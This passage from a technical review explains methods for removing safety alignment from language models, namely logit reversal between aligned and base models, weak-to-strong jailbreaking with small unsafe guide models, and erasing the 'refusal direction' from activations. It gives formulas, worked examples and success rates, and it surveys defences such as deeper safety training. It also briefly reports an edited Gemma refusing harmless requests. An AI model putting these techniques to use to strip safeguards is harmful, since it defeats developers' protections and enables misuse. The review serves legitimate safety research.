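The rate rose by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 on harmful requests and 2.7 to 4.6 on harmless ones. In every model family, more than half of the total increase came from replies to harmless requests. For instance, when asked why turkeys became a Thanksgiving food, the reversed Llama-2 produced a tirade that the judges flagged for hate. Such replies would be no use to someone seeking practical help with a crime. The experiments did not measure whether harmful answers were accurate or useful.

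Reversal also worked when the aligned model came from a different family. Zhou and colleagues could combine Llama-1, Llama-2 and Alpaca because they share a vocabulary. Llama-2-chat, which its developers had optimised for safety, raised the Llama-1 base model's rate from 19.5% to 33.5%, slightly above the 32.0% reached with Llama-1's own aligned version. With the Alpaca base model, the rate reached 46.2%, against 47.0% with Alpaca's own aligned counterpart. The derivation fits these mismatched pairs less well, because neither model was trained from the other and so their difference doesn't come from a single training run. Their success suggests that contrast with almost any safety-trained model can produce much of the effect.

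### Why harm rises and then falls as α grows

Zhou and colleagues found that as α increased, the harmful rate typically rose and then fell. Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all followed this pattern. In their samples from the 7-billion-parameter model, larger values of α led to repetition, and then to rows of asterisks and malformed links. They compare this to reward over-optimisation, in which training a model too hard to maximise a reward makes its text worse.

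Adding a stray symbol to the vocabulary in the three-token example shows how this can happen. Suppose the base model gives the symbol a probability of 0.001 and the aligned model gives it 0.000001. The other probabilities barely change.

| Token | λ = 0 | λ = −0.5 | λ = −1 | λ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rude | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| stray symbol | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.98 |

Alignment made "rude" 10 times less likely and the symbol 1,000 times less likely. The symbol starts with a low probability, but each further unit of α multiplies its weight by 1,000 and that of "rude" by only 10, so the symbol eventually becomes more likely than "rude". A real vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, and both models assign most of them a near-zero probability at any given point. The ratios between such tiny probabilities may have nothing to do with harm.

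The value of α at which text breaks down differs between pairs of models. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) explain why in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, which uses the same contrast to study rare coding errors. One unit of α is the distance between the base model and one particular fine-tuned version of it, so the same α can shift one pair much more than another. Across six fine-tuned versions of a single base model, the error rates followed different curves when plotted against α, but nearly the same curve when plotted against the KL divergence from the base model.

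### Whether stronger alignment backfires

Llama-2 and Mistral differ in much more than the strength of their alignment, so comparing families cannot show whether safer models become more harmful when reversed. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained their own series. They first fine-tuned a base model on both the preferred and the rejected answers in Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset. From that model they trained seven aligned models, with penalties of different strengths, using direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. They then reversed each aligned model with several values of α. For comparison, they also trained seven harmful models directly by swapping the preferred and rejected answers. A reward model trained on the same dataset scored the safety of the replies to harmful questions.

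Over most of the range, the safer the aligned model was, the less safe its reversed version became. At α = 1, reversal produced more harmful replies than direct training. In theory the two should match there, because their exact solutions are the same. The difference must come from imperfect training, the token-by-token approximation, or both.

The effect weakened sharply at the strongest alignment. The reversed models gave replies too short to contain much harm, and they were far less harmful than directly trained models. Values of α above 1 widened this gap, while smaller values still worked. Zhou and colleagues suspect that a very harmful answer needs adjustments across the whole response, which a token-by-token method cannot make.

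The mathematics supports part of this explanation. For λ between 0 and 1, mixing token by token gives too much weight to responses that pass through points where the models disagree. For λ below 0, it gives them too little, because the method divides by Z_t, the sum before rescaling, which is larger than 1 at those points. In the earlier example, where the two models disagree only after the opening "Look", the token-by-token mixture at λ = −1 still opens with "Look" in half of all replies, while the whole-response mixture would do so in 89%. The approximation gives too little weight to openings that lead to harm only later, and this error grows as the two models grow further apart.

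Even where the pattern holds, it is weaker evidence than it looks. The test varied only the penalty β, and the exponent in the exact solution is −α · r/β, so halving β changes the reversed model exactly as doubling α would. In the three-token example, reversing the stricter model at λ = −0.5 gives "rude" nearly the same probability (0.72) as reversing the milder one at λ = −1 (0.71). An attacker who has a weakly aligned model could therefore compensate by choosing a larger α. Stronger alignment gives that attacker an extra advantage only if it makes the difference between the two models track harm more closely, so that reversal adds less noise.

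In *The AI Alignment Paradox*, West and Aydin (2024) argue that a model has to learn what is bad in order to learn what is good. Once alignment training has separated this distinction from everything else in the data, an attacker may find it easier to reverse the distinction without changing the model's other behaviour. They apply the argument to changes in a model's activations, to jailbreak prompts, and to a separate "value editor" that rewrites an aligned model's answers. To train such an editor, an attacker would ask the aligned model to turn objectionable statements into acceptable ones, then train the editor on the same pairs in reverse. A better-aligned model would supply better pairs. This attack would need no access to logits or weights. However, the paper is an opinion article, and West and Aydin call for others to investigate the paradox systematically.

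The premise has some indirect support. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* compared aligned models with their base versions after removing the parameters most involved in harmful answers. Harmfulness dropped sharply in the aligned models with little loss of general ability, while the base models showed a worse trade-off. The paper concludes that alignment changes both when models refuse and how they encode harmfulness internally. This fits the idea that training isolates the distinction, but the experiment used that separation to reduce harm and did not test whether it makes reversal easier.

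*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that alignment techniques' failure to prevent misuse does not imply that they make misuse easier. Removing a model's refusals supports only the claim that alignment fails to prevent misuse. Reversal could support the claim that alignment makes misuse easier, because it uses the aligned model to get more harmful output than the base model gives. It is therefore important to know how much of the increase comes from the aligned model.

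### How much the aligned model contributes

The derivation compares two models that receive the same prompt. In the experiments on the four families, only the base model received the malicious instruction. The quantity that α multiplies therefore has two parts:

log π_base(y | malicious) − log π_align(y | default) = [log π_base(y | malicious) − log π_base(y | default)] + [log π_base(y | default) − log π_align(y | default)]

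The first bracket is the effect of the instruction on the base model. The second is the implicit reward with its sign reversed, and it is the only one that depends on alignment.

Contrasting the base model with itself gives a rough estimate of the first part, which accounted for 14% of the total increase in Mistral, 43% in Llama-2, 55% in Llama-1 and 67% in Alpaca. The rest is a plausible estimate of what the aligned model added, although the benign instruction in that comparison differed from the aligned models' default. Zhou and colleagues also tried to strengthen the base-only contrast by adding five examples of safe answers to the benign prompt, but this closed little of the gap. This suggests that the aligned model contributes something that prompting does not easily reproduce.

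Another comparison makes the practical danger look smaller. With five examples of harmful answers in its prompt, the base model alone became about as harmful as the basic form of reversal. Reversal also became more harmful with these examples, so it kept an advantage. But an attacker with a base model can already get a similar increase by adding examples to the prompt, without a second model.

The implicit reward covers everything that fine-tuning changed, including how varied the answers are, so the aligned model's contribution may not all concern safety. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) measured variety in Qwen3-14B by sampling ten answers to each of 200 questions and grouping similar ones. The base model's answers fell into 9.3 groups per question on average, and the aligned model's into 3.6. Reversing alignment would push a model away from the aligned model's few standard answers, even when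 they are all harmless.

The implicit reward may also respond to wording more than to meaning. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared implicit rewards with reward models that compute a score directly from a language model's internal representation of the text. The implicit rewards relied more on superficial features of individual tokens, and often judged answers less accurately when the wording changed. The study concerns ranking answers and does not measure the effects of reversal, but it suggests that a negative weight partly pushes the model away from the typical phrasing of a safe answer.

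Zhou and colleagues question the open release of such pairs of models. But anyone who can carry out the reversal already has the base model, so the added risk is the gap between the reversed model and the base model, which is much smaller than the gap between the reversed model and the aligned one. A developer that publishes only an aligned model withholds the base model used in the reversal, although the mixed-family results show that another base model with the same vocabulary may work instead.

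Needing a shared vocabulary is probably a weaker barrier than it was in 2024. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) mixes the outputs of models with different vocabularies to make less safe models refuse more often. Across five model pairs, refusals on a set of harmful requests rose from 38.1% to 91.5%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model, most of the gain came from the first three mixed steps. The paper used the aligned model to add safety, so the technique remains untested with a negative weight.

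### Evidence from newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the attack on the chat models of 2025 or 2026. Research on tampering has concentrated on other methods. *TamperBench* (2026), for example, tests 21 open-weight models against nine attacks that change a model's weights or internal representations. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found that the technical reports of most frontier open-weight models include no tampering evaluations.

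Researchers have, however, applied the same arithmetic to newer models to find faults. *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, a 2025 report from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, takes a model before and after a stage of training and amplifies the change, which means setting λ above 1 in the notation used here. Emulated disalignment uses the same formula with the two models swapped.

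In one experiment, Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama 3.2 model on data that included 5% bad medical advice. Asked an unrelated question about a marriage, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts. With amplification, it did so about once in 30, and the answers remained coherent. Goodfire also found that larger coefficients made the text less coherent, as Zhou and colleagues had. Anthropic included a section on the technique in its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which *Diff Mining* (2026) cites. A developer can run this test on its own closed model because it has the logits of both versions.

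Reichherzer and colleagues come closest to testing reversal on a recent model. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from 2025, to write more secure code, then moved its logits back toward those of the base model and past them. In their main example, a secure answer compares two secret codes without leaking information through timing, and a failure uses an ordinary comparison. Two thousand attempts typically produced no failures from either the base model or the fine-tuned one. At a suitable negative weight, 124 out of 1,024 attempts failed.

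As the weight became more negative, the failure rate first grew roughly exponentially and then levelled off. The researchers used the exponential part of the curve to estimate how often the original models fail. In 37 of 41 test cases, their estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. Reversal therefore works on at least one 2025 model, and predictably enough to estimate failure rates. But the fine-tuning in these experiments targeted a narrow coding habit, a much simpler change than training a chat model to refuse.

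The same experiments suggest that a reversed model is not just a base model with amplified faults. Reversal made failure common, but on some longer programming tasks, where code can be insecure in several ways, the reversed model's failures included none of the faulty programs that the fine-tuned model had written.

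## Transferring a loss of safety from small models to a large one

Reversing the alignment of a 70-billion-parameter model with a negative weight requires running two models of that size at once. Weak-to-strong jailbreaking, which Zhao and colleagues described in 2024, needs only one large model. It takes the difference between a safe and an unsafe version of a small model and adds it to the large model's logits. The arithmetic came from earlier research on making models less toxic and more helpful.

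### Steering a large model with small ones

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, wanted to stop GPT-2 from continuing harmless prompts with toxic text. They trained two further copies of GPT-2 on online comments. The "expert" learned from comments that no annotator had marked as toxic, and the "anti-expert" from comments that at least half of the annotators had. At each token, the researchers added the difference between the two to the original model's logits:

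z = z_base + α · (z_expert − z_anti-expert)

In terms of probabilities, this multiplies the base model's probability for each token by the α-th power of the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's. The researchers also limited the choice to tokens to which the base model already assigned a high probability, so the difference could not promote an improbable one.

They sampled 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. GPT-2 alone produced toxic text at least once for 52% of the prompts, and the combination did so for 13%. Experts built on the smallest GPT-2 lowered the rate about as much (to 12%), but the text was somewhat less fluent. The method also worked on a small version of GPT-3, where the rate fell from 52% to 11%, even though OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the 100 most likely tokens.

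Changing the sign of α also reversed the method's effect. In a second experiment, Liu, Sap and colleagues trained the pair on positive and negative film reviews. With a positive α, 94% of continuations of neutral prompts were positive, compared with 4% with a negative α of the same size. They warned that people could use the technique to generate hateful text automatically.

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, derived the same formula from the implicit reward. They took the implicit reward from a pair of small models and added it to a larger base model's log-probability:

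log π(y|x) = log π_large base(y|x) + [log π_small aligned(y|x) − log π_small base(y|x)] − log Z(x)

The result approximates a large model fine-tuned on the reward that the small one learned. Like DeRa, the method rescales the probabilities at each token. In tests on Llama and Falcon models, using a larger base model mainly improved factual accuracy, while taking the difference between fine-tuned and base versions from larger models mainly improved helpfulness. This fits the view that pretraining supplies most of a model's knowledge and fine-tuning mostly changes how the model uses it.

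Mitchell and colleagues also built an early version of an adjustable harmlessness weight. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to be helpful and another to be harmless, then mixed the two models' implicit rewards in varying proportions. Changing the proportions shifted the answers smoothly between helpfulness and harmlessness without retraining, and applying the mixed reward to a 70-billion-parameter base model improved the trade-off between the two.

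Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, tested the formula on standard benchmarks. They added the difference between the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat and its base model to the logits of the 70-billion-parameter base model. On average over five measures, this closed 88% of the gap between the large base model and its own chat version. Four of the measures show how uneven the transfer was:

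| Llama-2-70B | Base | With the 7B difference | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on open-ended instructions | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| Toxic responses | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TruthfulQA answers both true and informative | 53.9% | 85.1% | 79.6% |

The small models transferred the whole reduction in toxicity but only about half of the gain in mathematics. Declining to continue a hateful text apparently transfers more easily than calculating correctly. On TruthfulQA, many of the tokens whose probability rose most came from stock phrases, such as "There is no scientific" and "I cannot provide".

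Liu, Han and colleagues also tried the method on GPT-3.5, a closed model. Its API returned only five log-probabilities per token and could not continue a partly written reply, so they could test only multiple-choice questions with one-token answers. They trained a small model further on recent news articles, then added the difference between its predictions and those of its original version to GPT-3.5's predictions. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%. They encouraged companies to share output probabilities so that customers could adapt closed models in this way, but the same access would also help an attacker.

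### Replacing the expert with an unsafe model

In weak-to-strong jailbreaking, the large model is already aligned, and the small pair consists of an unsafe model and an aligned one. At each token, the method samples from

π(token) ∝ π_large aligned(token) · [π_small unsafe(token) / π_small aligned(token)]^α

where α sets how strongly the small pair influences the result. All three models must share a vocabulary.

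Suppose that a harmful request can receive only two openings, "Sorry" and "Sure", and that α is 1.

| Opening | Large aligned | Small aligned | Small unsafe | Ratio of small models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Sure | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 19 | 0.88 |

The large model favours "Sorry" over "Sure" by 49 to 1, but the small pair shifts the odds towards "Sure" by a factor of 361. Suppose that later in the answer, the large model gives two possible words probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30. The small models nearly agree on these words, as the aligned one gives them 0.50 and 0.50 and the unsafe one gives them 0.52 and 0.48. The combined probabilities are 0.72 and 0.28, close to the large model's own. The small pair therefore mainly changes how the answer begins, while the large model supplies most of the rest.

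The example matches Zhao and colleagues' finding that aligned and unsafe models differ most in the first few tokens. They also found that the unsafe small model differed more from the aligned 13-billion-parameter model than from the aligned 7-billion-parameter one, and they interpreted this as stronger resistance in the larger model.

The attacked large models also did more than copy the unsafe small model. Their answers shared only some of its wording, scoring between 0.16 and 0.21 on BLEU, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1. The answers were closer in meaning, with similarity scores of about 0.79 to 0.87.

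### Why safety training concentrates on the first tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) named this pattern shallow safety alignment. Qi, Panda and colleagues compared the aligned and base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on harmful answers and again found the largest differences in the first few tokens. Llama-2-chat began 96% of its responses to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

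Starting a base model's answers with a short refusal is enough to make the model look safe. GPT-4 judged 69% of the Llama-2 base model's answers harmful when they had no prescribed opening, but only between 2% and 16% when they began with one of several short refusals. For Gemma's base model, the rate fell from 85% to between 1% and 14%. A base model was trained on enough ordinary text to continue "I cannot" with a refusal, so safety training can achieve most of its effect by making such openings likely.

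According to Qi and colleagues, the usual training methods give a model little reason to learn more than how to open with a refusal. People who write example answers do not begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful beginning that it could learn to recover from.

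Later papers argue that the training procedure also contributes. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) points out that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive a training signal from many parts of the answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) emphasises how predictable a refusal becomes once it has started. When a model trains on an example answer, the push on the correct token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. A token with a probability of 0.20 receives a push of 0.80, and one with a probability of 0.99 receives a push of 0.01. If the base model can already finish a refusal, most of the learning takes place at the opening.

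Lyu and colleagues' theorem applies when the base model gives every token after a certain point a probability above 1 − ε. The gradient of its next-token probabilities, which measures how much a small change in the parameters would alter them, is then below C · √(2ε) at those positions, where C is an upper bound on how strongly the parameters affect the logits. Training in small steps therefore leaves the later probabilities close to the base model's. Real text is less predictable than the theorem requires. In two Llama base models, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, but only to around 0.5. Lyu and colleagues accept that this supports a softer version of their assumption. The theorem therefore explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

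Starting a reply with harmful tokens does not guarantee a harmful answer. When Qi and colleagues started Llama-2-7B-chat's reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model produced harmful text 42% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57%. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier finding that forcing Llama-2 to begin with "Sure" succeeded only 33% of the time. A small unsafe model probably does better because it influences every token. If the large model starts to return to a refusal, the two small models' probabilities are likely to differ again, and their ratio makes the refusal less likely.

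Shallow alignment also describes a model's output better than its internal state. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through harmful answers and examined the activations there. They distinguished harmful from harmless text more clearly as the answer grew longer. The model therefore still carries information about harm deep into an answer, even when its next-token probabilities favor continuing the harmful text.

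### Success rates and severity of the answers

Zhao and colleagues presented the attack at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, with most results from models released in 2023. They used two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench with 520 and MaliciousInstruct with 100, and counted an attack as successful when the reply contained none of a list of refusal phrases. Their main results concern Llama-2-chat:

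| Method | 13B, AdvBench | 13B, MaliciousInstruct | 70B, AdvBench | 70B, MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Automated prompt search | 25.4% | 26.0% | 56.2% | 79.0% |
| Best of 20 sampling temperatures | 94.0% | 93.0% | 80.3% | 99.0% |
| Weak-to-strong, ordinary base model as guide | 39.8% | 37.0% | 35.7% | 35.0% |
| Weak-to-strong, unsafe fine-tuned model as guide | 99.4% | 99.0% | 99.2% | 100.0% |

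The temperature results show that an answer can lack a refusal phrase without being very harmful. Keeping the most harmful of 20 attempts for each MaliciousInstruct request succeeded against the 70-billion-parameter model almost as often as the weak-to-strong attack did. But GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of these answers at an average of only 2.5 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 4.2 for the weak-to-strong answers. A score of 2 means a cautious or general reply with nothing openly objectionable in it.

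Harm scores are therefore better evidence than the success rates that the attack works. They also support the claim that it draws on the large model's abilities:

| GPT-4 harm score (1 to 5) | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 7B model alone | 3.47 | 3.66 |
| Attacked 13B model | 3.84 | 4.09 |
| Attacked 70B model | 4.07 | 4.22 |

The score rose with the size of the attacked model. A separate reward model gave the same ordering. However, neither score measures whether the information is correct or useful. In the paper's example of a higher score reflecting greater harm, the answer with the top score of 5 does little more than define the offence and say that the authorities take it seriously. People also rated 100 answers, and their ratings correlated with GPT-4's at 0.47 and with the reward model's at 0.43. The paper calls these correlations strong, but they are usually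 considered moderate.

Results for other model families are weaker evidence of the attack's effect, because those models had little safety to lose. Before any attack, Vicuna-13B already answered 85% and 89% of the harmful requests in the two sets, InternLM-20B answered 92% and 97%, and Baichuan2-13B answered 68% and 82%. All three rose to 99% or 100%. The Llama-2 results do show a well-aligned model losing its refusals. The attack on Llama-2 also succeeded 96% to 97% of the time on two broader benchmarks, and it still worked when the researchers added a system prompt. The newest target was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a 2024 model, which answered more than 95% of the MaliciousInstruct requests when guided by an unsafe 8-billion-parameter model.

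### The training behind the small guide

The attack does not fine-tune the large model, but its success rates above 99% depend on fine-tuning a small one. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter aligned model on 100 harmful questions and answers until it lost its safety behaviour. When they instead used a base model as the guide, which required no fine-tuning, the success rate fell to between 35% and 40%.

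The formula suggests why. Adding the difference between the small base model and the small aligned one to a large aligned model approximately undoes the large model's safety training. At α = 1, the result should be at best something like the large base model, which still refuses some requests. A guide trained on harmful answers differs more from the small aligned model than the small base model does, so it can make the large model refuse less often than the large base model. In the two-word example, using a base model that opens with "Sorry" 35% of the time as the guide would raise the probability of "Sure" to 0.42, compared with 0.88 for the unsafe guide.

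The 35% to 40% may also understate what a base model can do. On AdvBench, GPT-4 gave an average harm score of 3.36 to the answers from the 70-billion-parameter model guided by a base model. If 64% of the replies were refusals, which score 1, the average over all replies could not exceed about 2.4. Either the score covers only the successful answers, or some harmful answers were counted as refusals because they contained phrases from the list used to detect them.

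Training the small guide takes little compute. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 100 harmful examples, its harmfulness rate rose from 1.5% to 76% after four parameter updates and 88% after six. The probabilities of the first few tokens changed most. When they repeated this kind of fine-tuning but penalised changes to the first five tokens much more heavily than changes to later ones, harmfulness rose to only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could impose such a penalty, but someone with the weights would leave it out.

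The saving therefore comes from fine-tuning a small model instead of a large one, but running two 7-billion-parameter models alongside a 70-billion-parameter one adds about 20% to the computation for each token. Zhao and colleagues also tried an unsafe 1.3-billion-parameter model, which developers had made by removing most of the parameters from a larger Llama-2 model. Two models of this size add only 3.7%, and the attack still succeeded on 74% of AdvBench requests to the 70-billion-parameter model.

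Weak-to-strong jailbreaking can also succeed more often than fine-tuning the target itself. For Llama-2-13B on AdvBench, fine-tuning succeeded 93.7% of the time and the mixture succeeded 99.4% of the time. The researchers suspect that raising α exaggerates the contrast between the small models, which is the same extrapolation that Zhou and colleagues' reversal relies on.

### Gradient ascent and deeper safety training

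Zhao and colleagues proposed a simple defence for developers to apply before releasing a model. It uses gradient ascent, which adjusts the parameters to make example answers less likely, the opposite of ordinary training. The researchers applied 100 steps of gradient ascent to Llama-2-13B-chat, using 200 harmful questions with answers. The model lost little general ability. Its accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 32.2% to 31.5% with one worked example in the prompt, and from 35.03% to 34.95% with three.

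The gradient ascent defence lowers the success rate of the weak-to-strong attack by only 5 to 10 percentage points, from 99% to roughly 90%. The success rate of simpler attacks that only change the sampling settings falls by 20 to 40 points. The 20% reduction reported in the paper's introduction therefore does not apply to weak-to-strong jailbreaking. The defence makes the large model less likely to begin a harmful answer, but under the attack's formula, the attacker controls the small pair and can raise α to compensate.

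Extending safety training beyond the opening of a response had larger effects on other attacks. Qi and colleagues further trained Llama-2-7B-chat on 256 examples that started with part of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal, along with ordinary requests to preserve its usefulness. The success rate of attacks that supplied the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer fell from 57.0% to 4.5%, and that of attacks that changed the sampling settings fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on everyday instructions declined slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

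Lyu and colleagues found that this kind of training protects mainly the position it covers. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat in three ways, then placed 50 tokens of harmful text either at the start of a reply or partway through a refusal. The success rates were:

| Further training | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text partway through a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 80.4% | 80.4% |
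| Refusals that follow a harmful opening | 9.0% | 22.3% |
| Refusals that follow harmful text at the position where recovery is hardest | 11.0% | 3.4% |

The third method trains on the position from which the current model is most likely to continue the harmful text. It kept most of the protection at the start and added far more in the middle.

The order of training examples may matter too. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) introduced examples in stages and measured how strongly the resulting models suppressed unsafe text at each position. Across three models, total suppression was about three times as large as with standard direct preference optimisation. Between tokens 20 and 100, where the effect of shallow alignment has usually faded, suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale.

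None of these papers tested deeper training against the weak-to-strong attack. It should help when the attacker's small models are shallowly aligned, because their ratio approaches 1 later in the answer, while the large model can still go back to refusing. But if the small aligned model has had the same deeper training, it would also differ from an unsafe copy further into the answer, and the attack might regain much of its effectiveness.

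*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still described the safety alignment of current models as shallow. Its method trains a model to write an assessment of the request and then a decision before it replies. The differences between the models with and without this training spread across the assessment, peak around the decision and fade afterwards. The paper concludes that this removes the single point that attackers of shallow alignment exploit. But when the researchers overwrote the decision, the reply became safer or less safe to match. Someone who controls how the model picks its tokens could overwrite the decision in the same way.

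## Removing the refusal direction from a model's activations

The attacks described so far work on a model's output scores, and most combine the scores of two or more models. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues needed only the aligned model, and stopped it from refusing by erasing one direction from its activations. They studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families.

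### Finding the direction

The researchers gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded its activations just before it began to reply. At each point in the network they averaged the activations for each group and took the difference:

r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

Requests within a group differ in topic, length and wording, but averaging their activations cancels out much of that variation. Subtracting one group's average from the other's leaves whatever consistently separates the two groups, including the activity that leads to a refusal.

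This gave one candidate vector for each layer and token position. To choose among them, the researchers used another 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. They kept the candidate that best stopped refusals when erased, as long as adding it caused refusals and erasing it barely changed the model's predictions on harmless requests. They measured refusal by adding up the probabilities of the tokens that open common refusal phrases, such as the "I" of "I cannot". Most refusals begin with one of a few such phrases, so the researchers did not need to generate full replies.

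Choosing the direction took about an hour for the largest models. Arditi and colleagues estimate that removing refusal from a 70-billion-parameter model costs less than $5 in computing.

They call r the refusal direction because of its effect on refusal, but leave open what it represents. The two groups of requests differ in harmfulness as well as in whether the model refuses them, so r might represent "harm" or "danger".

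### The projection in two dimensions

Let r̂ be the vector r scaled to length 1. Directional ablation replaces every activation x with

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ · x)

The dot product r̂ · x is the component of x along the refusal direction r̂. Multiplying it by r̂ gives the part of x along that direction, which the formula subtracts from x.

Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the average activation is (5, 10) for harmful requests and (−1, 2) for harmless ones. Then r is (6, 8), which has length 10, and r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). A particular harmful request produces the activation (4, 7). Its component along r̂ is

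0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 7 = 8

and subtracting 8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.8, 6.4) leaves (−0.8, 0.6). The component of this new vector along r̂ is 0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. Everything at right angles to r̂ stays as it was.

Arditi and colleagues applied the projection at every layer and every token because later layers could otherwise add the component back. To test the opposite effect, they added r to the activations of harmless requests at one layer. In the example, this moves the average for harmless requests from (−1, 2) to (5, 10), the average for harmful requests.

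### Necessary and sufficient

The researchers tested removal on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. Refusals fell in all 13 models. In Llama-3-8B, the share of replies containing a refusal phrase dropped from 95% to 1%, and the share that Llama Guard 2 classified as safe dropped from 97% to 15%.

Adding the direction made the models refuse ordinary instructions. Gemma-7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying the information could be dangerous. It also refused to list verbs in the present continuous, which it called illegal and unethical.

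Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal, meaning that removing it makes a model rarely refuse harmful requests, and adding it makes a model refuse requests it would otherwise answer. The evidence for sufficiency is weaker for some models than for others. For Llama-3-8B, adding the direction raised the average log-odds of a refusal opening on harmless requests to 7.7, or near certainty. For Llama-3-70B, the figure was 0.13, or roughly an even chance.

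A model may have more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differ but share a substantial common component.

The edited Llama-3-8B could still repeat a refusal sentence word for word when asked, so the edit had not simply blocked the stock phrases. A second experiment used a jailbreak prompt, a string of apparent nonsense found by automated search, that makes Qwen-1.8B answer harmful requests. Without the string, 128 harmful requests produced activations strongly aligned with the refusal direction. Adding a random string of the same length changed little, but the jailbreak string reduced the alignment to about the level of harmless requests. The attention heads that contribute most to the direction also shifted their attention from the request to the jailbreak string. The experiment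 covered only one string and one small model, but it suggests that some jailbreak prompts suppress the component that directional ablation erases.

The direction's origin is less clear. Arditi and colleagues compared four chat models with their base models and found that harmful requests already activate the chat model's refusal direction in the base model. They infer that safety training connects refusal to an existing feature. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) computed a direction from the base version of OLMo-3 and found that its cosine similarity to the aligned model's direction was 0.155, where 1 means identical and values near 0 mean unrelated. This is above the 0.07 that matched random directions rarely exceeded, but low enough to suggest that training built most of the direction anew. The two findings are compatible because a direction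 can separate two groups of requests without closely matching the difference between their average activations.

### Erasing, subtracting or resetting the component

A user could also suppress refusal by subtracting r from every activation. In the two-dimensional example, the components along r̂ would change as follows:

| Component along r̂ | Harmful average | Harmless average |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 11 | 1 |
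| Direction erased | 0 | 0 |
| r subtracted | 1 | −9 |
| Component reset to the harmless average | 1 | 1 |

Subtracting the refusal direction moves the activations for harmful requests to where those for harmless requests normally lie, but it also pushes the activations for harmless requests far outside their usual range. Erasing the direction moves the activations for harmless requests only slightly.

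Arditi and colleagues found a matching difference in how well the models predicted text. They measured cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives each actual token. On text that the unmodified Llama-3-8B had written in reply to harmless requests, the loss was 0.195 for the original model, 0.213 with the direction erased and 0.441 with r subtracted. These losses correspond to typical token probabilities of 82%, 81% and 64%. Both changes stopped refusals about equally well. Fine-tuning the model on 243 harmful examples was slightly more effective at stopping refusals and gave a loss of 0.273.

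Erasing works well in the example because the harmless average happens to lie close to zero. If the two averages were 51 and 41, ablation would move both to 0, far from anything the model normally computes. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that zero has no special status as the point where refusal is absent. They reset the component to the harmless average and then add a chosen amount of r:

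x′ = x − r̂(r̂ · x) + r̂(r̂ · μ_harmless) + αr

Setting α = 0 gives every request the average harmless request's component along the refusal direction, and α = 1 gives it the average harmful request's component. Marshall and colleagues tested this on ten models. The correction mattered most for a recurrent model, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. Plain ablation made this model produce strings of numbers and word fragments, but with the correction it wrote coherent text.

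The correction also gives more predictable control. When the researchers only added r to Llama-3-8B's activations, the model could answer a harmless request and refuse a harmful one at the same coefficient. With the corrected formula, its behaviour depended mostly on α and much less on the request, though control was still imperfect.

### Writing the change into the weights

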